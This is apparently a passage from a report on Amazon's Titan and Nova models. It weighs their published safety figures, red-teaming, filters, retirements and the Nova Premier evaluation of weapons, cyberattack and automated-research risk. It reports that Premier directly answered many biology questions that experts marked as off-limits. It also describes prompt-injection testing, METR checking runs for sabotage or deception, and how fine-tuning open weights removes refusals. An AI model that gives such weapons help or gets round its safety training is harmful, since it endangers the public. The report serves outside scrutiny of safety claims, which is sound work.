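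AWS also used red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming was another of the White House commitments, and Amazon's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024) cites the repeated red-teaming of Titan Text. According to the card, each round and the fixes that followed reduced "highly undesired completions" by 3.5% on average. AWS does not give the starting level or the number of rounds. If each round removed 3.5% of the remaining undesired completions, ten rounds would remove only about 30% of the original total.

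The card for the image generator covers its second version, as of December 2024. AWS suggests uses such as advertising, product design and book illustration, but warns that hands and faces may come out wrong and that text longer than a few words will usually be illegible. AWS designed the system not to draw famous people or existing characters such as Fred Flintstone.

AWS writes in this card that the filters "accurately block 96.7% of toxic content" in a set of about 2,000 prompts, "with 78.9% recall". The 96.7% is easy to misread, because it is the share of all prompts, toxic and harmless, that the system handled correctly. Recall, by AWS's definitions, is the share of toxic prompts that the system blocks, so about 21 in every 100 got through. Both figures can be true only if toxic prompts made up at most about 16% of the set, because otherwise the missed ones alone would have pushed accuracy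 below 96.7%. A filter that blocked nothing would then have been at least 84% accurate, so the 78.9% is the better guide for a customer worried about toxic pictures.

The fairness results are more informative and less flattering. AWS asked for pictures of people with various combinations of age, gender and skin color, and the filters blocked 8% of the prompts even though all were harmless. AWS does not say which groups the blocked prompts described. This matters because a filter that blocked prompts for dark-skinned people more often would be unfair even if every picture it allowed were good. When prompts named only an occupation, the gap between men and women was under 5% for nine of the 14 occupations, but 99% of the housekeepers were women. AWS deserves credit for publishing that figure, and customers can act on it by specifying gender in their prompts.

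Both cards also mention the catastrophic risks that Philomin left out of his interviews. AWS saw "no indications" that Titan gave people more access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats than they could get from internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts. AWS doesn't describe any test that supports this conclusion. Including paid experts in the comparison also sets a lenient standard, because few people who wanted to make a weapon could hire one.

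Customers with access to the model could check some of these results by rerunning BoolQ, CivilComments and BBQ, which are public. Their scores might differ somewhat because AWS does not give its exact prompts and settings. Customers could also test Titan on their own material, as AWS repeatedly urges them to. At the April 2024 briefing, Philomin presented a Bedrock tool for comparing models in this way. For the bank, a few hundred real questions from its customers would be a better guide than any figure in the card.

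Customers could not check the results that matter most for safety. The rates of harmful responses and wrongful refusals, the 90% of harmful image prompts blocked and the test of pictures of people all come from AWS's private test sets. AWS has good reason to keep these prompts private, since a published list would help people get around the filters, and a model trained on it would score well without being any safer. But AWS could have let an independent tester use the prompts in confidence, or at least published the number of prompts and Titan's failure rate in each category. The bank could then have seen whether the failures were mostly mild insults or instructions for hurting someone, which a single figure of 0.68% does not show.

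## The move from Titan to Nova

Amazon announced a new family of models, Nova, at re:Invent in December 2024, seven months after AWS released Titan Text Premier. The first five models were Nova Micro, which handles only text; Lite and Pro, which also accept images and video; Canvas, which generates images; and Reel, which generates short videos. Nova Premier followed on April 30, 2025, and could take in a 400-page document or a 90-minute video at once.

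Amazon (2025) published the technical report on Nova Premier under the name of its Artificial General Intelligence organization, whereas AWS had trained Titan. Philomin may therefore have been less involved in Nova's safeguards than in Titan's, although his exact role in either is unclear.

### Philomin on cost and choice

Philomin promoted Nova on price in his Techstrong video interview, where he explained why AWS was offering a "less expensive family" of language models, according to Techstrong TV. The TechRadar article comes from the conference where Amazon launched Nova but doesn't name it. There, Philomin emphasized choice, saying that AWS's customers want to build their own products and that AWS hoped to give them access to more models than any other provider.

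Philomin's two arguments for Nova, cost and choice, match the customer concerns he had described to GeekWire in 2023. He is not known to have given safety as a reason for replacing Titan. He did tell the journalists that AWS had done a lot of work on responsible AI, but he was talking about regulation. A cheaper model can also be safer, so his sales pitch is not evidence about Nova's safeguards either way.

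### The Titan models still on offer

Bedrock no longer lists any Titan model that generates text. In March 2026, AWS's *Overview of Amazon Titan models* listed only two embedding models and the image generator. The dates below come mainly from AWS's *Model lifecycle*, as it stood in May 2026.

| Titan model | Position on Bedrock |
|---|---|
| Text Large | Retired October 27, 2025 |
| Text Lite, Express and Premier | Not among the supported models by March 2026 |
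| Image Generator, second version | Closed to new customers from December 30, 2025; due to retire June 30, 2026 |
| Text Embeddings V2 | Active in August 2026 |
| Multimodal Embeddings and the first text embedding model | Still listed in August 2026 |

The image generator has probably been retired, but two AWS pages leave this unclear. AWS's *Amazon*, a list of the company's own models on Bedrock, still included it in August, after its retirement date. In November, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* listed it neither as due to retire nor as retired, but that page also omitted Nova Premier, which was due to retire in September. A customer can check by sending the generator a request, because requests to a retired model fail.

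The embedding models are at less risk of being retired, and AWS's *Titan Text Embeddings V2* still marked that model as active in August. But they produce lists of numbers, so refusals and watermarks don't apply to them. Most of Titan's safeguards protected products that AWS has stopped selling or was due to stop selling by the middle of 2026.

AWS does not move a customer's application to a new model when it retires the old one. The bank with the help chatbot would have to choose a replacement, rewrite part of its software and repeat its safety tests, because it ran the earlier ones on Titan.

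### What Nova kept and what it added

Amazon organized Nova's safeguards around eight dimensions, which Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* lists as privacy and security, safety, fairness, veracity and robustness, explainability, controllability, governance, and transparency. They include all four terms Philomin used in 2023. The list predates Nova, since Amazon's report on Premier credits it to an AWS web page that its writers consulted two weeks before the launch. Amazon says it turned the dimensions into design objectives for every stage of Nova's development and built internal tests for each. It has contributed public tests for only three: fairness, privacy and security, and veracity and robustness.

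Amazon describes Nova's training data in almost the same words as Titan's: licensed, proprietary, open-source, and publicly available. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* contains a few more details, which Amazon gave to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Amazon said that it crawls the web, that the data covers more than 200 languages, and that it has a licensing agreement with the *New York Times*. It also said that it doesn't train its models on prompts sent through Bedrock. But it keeps conversations from Nova's own chat website and may use them to improve its services, including AI models.

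Amazon trained Nova's refusals with the same two methods it used for Titan, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It added example conversations in several languages and a separate reward model, which scores answers for responsible AI during training. Its tests cover English and eight other languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. This improves on Titan, whose safety features AWS intended for English only, but a company with customers who speak Polish, for example, would still have to do its own testing.

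*Building trust into AI*, an Amazon article reposted by the University of Washington, also describes training models against written policies. A policy team first writes down how a planned product should behave. Scientists can then turn a policy on privacy, for example, into exercises in which the model explains the concept or decides whether an action would break the rules. Later in training, a second language model can score the answers against written criteria. Amazon staff say that deleting all harmful material from the training data would leave a model unable to recognize harmful ideas, so they are exploring ways to put some of it back with an explanation of the harm.

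Written rules have an advantage over a large set of human preferences because people can read them and correct mistakes. But the article doesn't include the policies, so an outsider cannot tell whether a bad answer broke a rule or followed a bad rule. The article is also undated and mentions Nova only in connection with a student competition, so it is unclear how much of this work Amazon did for the launch models.

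Like Titan, Nova has an input filter and an output filter. Amazon says the input filter looks for offensive material and for attempts to get around the model's training. In Titan's design, the input filter ran before the system added retrieved documents. Amazon helped to address this weakness by building LLM-PIEval, a public test in which attackers hide instructions inside such documents, for example to misuse a banking service. Amazon Science gives no score for Nova on this test.

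Amazon told the Stanford-led index that Nova models on average gave safe responses to over 90% of about 2,400 harmful prompts. For Titan Text Premier, AWS reported that 0.68% of responses were harmful. These figures don't show which was safer, even though Nova's looks much worse, because Titan's test included harmless prompts and both prompt sets are private.

Amazon tested Nova against a wider range of attacks. Its red teams used more than 300 techniques. An automated system also generated prompts, kept those that produced bad answers, and built the next round from them. Amazon did not say how often any of the techniques worked.

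Canvas adds an invisible watermark to its images, and Reel adds one to each frame of its videos. Amazon says that the image watermark withstands rotation, resizing, flipping and color inversion, and that the video watermark survives a common form of compression. It does not list cropping, which Philomin had said could not remove Titan's watermark. Canvas also adds Content Credentials, as Titan's image generator did, but Amazon mentions none for Reel's videos. Amazon presented confidence scores as an improvement in the new detection tool, although Titan's tool already gave them.

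In December 2024, AWS announced service cards for the five Nova launch models and new ones for Titan's image generator and text embeddings (AWS, 2024). Amazon's figure of over 90% safe responses comes from the later card for Nova Premier. The figure is an average across Nova models, so one model could do much worse.

A customer who moves from Titan to Nova should check that their particular Nova model is on AWS's copyright indemnity list, and should keep their Titan records. The Titan text models were still on that list in August 2026, when they were no longer on Bedrock, which suggests that AWS still covers what people made with them.

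### The evaluation of Nova Premier

The largest addition was a published evaluation of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Amazon had released its Frontier Model Safety Framework at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, with a threshold for each of three dangers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model could give a non-expert enough help, beyond what public sources offer, to reliably make and use such a weapon.
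- **Cyberattacks:** the model could enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them.
- **Automated AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

Amazon promises not to release a model that crosses a threshold unless it has appropriate safeguards. The thresholds are high. For example, a model that helped a trained biologist make a weapon would not cross the first threshold, which covers only help given to non-experts.

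Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, concluded that Premier was safe for public release. They belong to Amazon's own responsible AI team, and their paper came out in July 2025, more than two months after the model and a few weeks after Philomin had left. Their main comparisons were with Nova Pro:

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
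| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 63% | 66% |
| Choosing the correction for a faulty laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% |
| Finding and correcting such faults in written answers | 10% | 23% |
| AI agents flagged for review in simulated research projects | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Simulated projects with at least one flag | 33% | 56% |

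The laboratory results matter more than the small gains in knowledge, since somebody trying to make a weapon needs a procedure that works.

Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, tested Premier for biological weapons risk with 120 questions about biology, and three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions, partly avoided another 18%, and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues give the failure rate as 61%, apparently the share of all the questions with that mark. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

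That finding is much less reassuring than "safe for public release", and it shows that the general figure of over 90% safe responses is a poor guide to how the model handles specialist questions. The study also did not measure the threshold directly. Amazon's framework describes controlled trials that compare people with and without access to the model, but Nemesys scored the model's answers without such a comparison. Krishna and colleagues call the study exploratory and promise more rigorous studies for later models.

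**Cyberattacks.** Premier showed more knowledge of computer security than Nova Pro but did no better on 40 exercises in which the solver breaks into a program to recover a hidden piece of text. Krishna and colleagues find this reassuring. But Amazon's answers to the transparency index put Premier's score on these exercises at about 80%, so Nova Pro was already good at them. The paper also describes six exercises in detail, apparently from a harder public set. Premier completed only the simplest, and in another a filter stopped it before it finished the attack.

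The paper attributes several of the failures to safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. If that is right, the result holds only while nobody finds a way around that training. Amazon's security teams also tried to get Premier to write malware that escapes detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. They judged Premier below the threshold, and the paper names no outside reviewer for these tests.

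**AI research.** Amazon gave Premier programming tasks like those AI researchers do, such as repairing a damaged language model. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, rescored Premier's work on six of them and found every solution either broken or clearly worse than the reference solution. METR also read records of the simulated projects and saw no sabotage or strategic deception. It agreed that Premier had not crossed the threshold, the best-supported of the three verdicts.

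METR noted, however, that Amazon's filters had been running during the simulations, and recommended repeating some of the simulations with the filters off. Amazon had promised in its framework to look for the limits of what a model can do. A test with the filters on cannot find those limits, because it measures the model and the filters together.

Amazon reported to the transparency index that it pays its outside evaluators, including METR and Nemesys. It did not disclose the terms, such as whether the evaluators could publish a finding that Amazon disliked. But Amazon included Nemesys's awkward conclusion and METR's criticism in the paper, which makes it more credible than if it had given only a verdict.

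Amazon does not appear to have published anything comparable for Titan, whose service cards describe no test of this kind.

### The 2025 transparency score

Amazon earned 20 of the first 62 points in the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 points in total. Those 62 points cover how a developer builds a model, what the model can do and how the developer handles its risks.

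Amazon earned three of the 20 points for data by naming the ways it acquires data, explaining why it generates synthetic data, and listing its processing methods. The last point was generous, since Amazon wrote little more than that it used two AWS tools to filter, deduplicate and enrich the data.

Amazon did not get the points for naming its main public datasets, stating how much data it used or explaining what it pays for licensed data. It also did not name its web crawler or say how a website can opt out, which a photographer would need to know to keep her pictures out of Nova.

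The score of three points on data does not necessarily show progress from Titan Text Express's zero in 2024, because the index used different questions that year and scored a different model. The totals from the two years are not directly comparable either.

### Nova 2 and the changes of 2026

In December 2025 Amazon announced four Nova 2 models and Nova Forge, a service that lets companies add their own data early in a model's training. *Amazon Nova 2*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reports that the lab could not find the public summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. A summary may still exist, but a document meant for the public should be easy to find. AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* links to a service card for that model, but AWS's general disclosure page doesn't specify what data Nova 2 was trained on.

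Amazon soon wound down much of the Nova family. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that by July 2026 the company was putting its effort into a single new frontier model. AWS retired Canvas and Reel on September 30 and had scheduled Premier to end on September 14, less than 17 months after its release. According to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), Nova 2 Lite, Forge and the speech model Nova 2 Sonic were to continue. The detailed evaluation of Premier therefore covers a model that AWS planned to withdraw, and its conclusion cannot be assumed to apply to the successors.

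On December 1, 2026, Amazon introduced Ergo, a model for programming and for agents that carry out long tasks (Amazon, 2026). Amazon stressed speed, low cost and control for the customer, much as Philomin had two years earlier. An analyst quoted in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) also saw cost and efficiency as Amazon's strategy.

Unlike Nova Premier, Ergo has open weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further. This weakens some of the protections that Amazon built for Titan and Nova. A customer who runs Ergo privately doesn't have to send prompts through Amazon's filters, and further training can make the model less likely to refuse requests. Open weights also let outside researchers test the model with no filters running, which METR had asked for with Premier.
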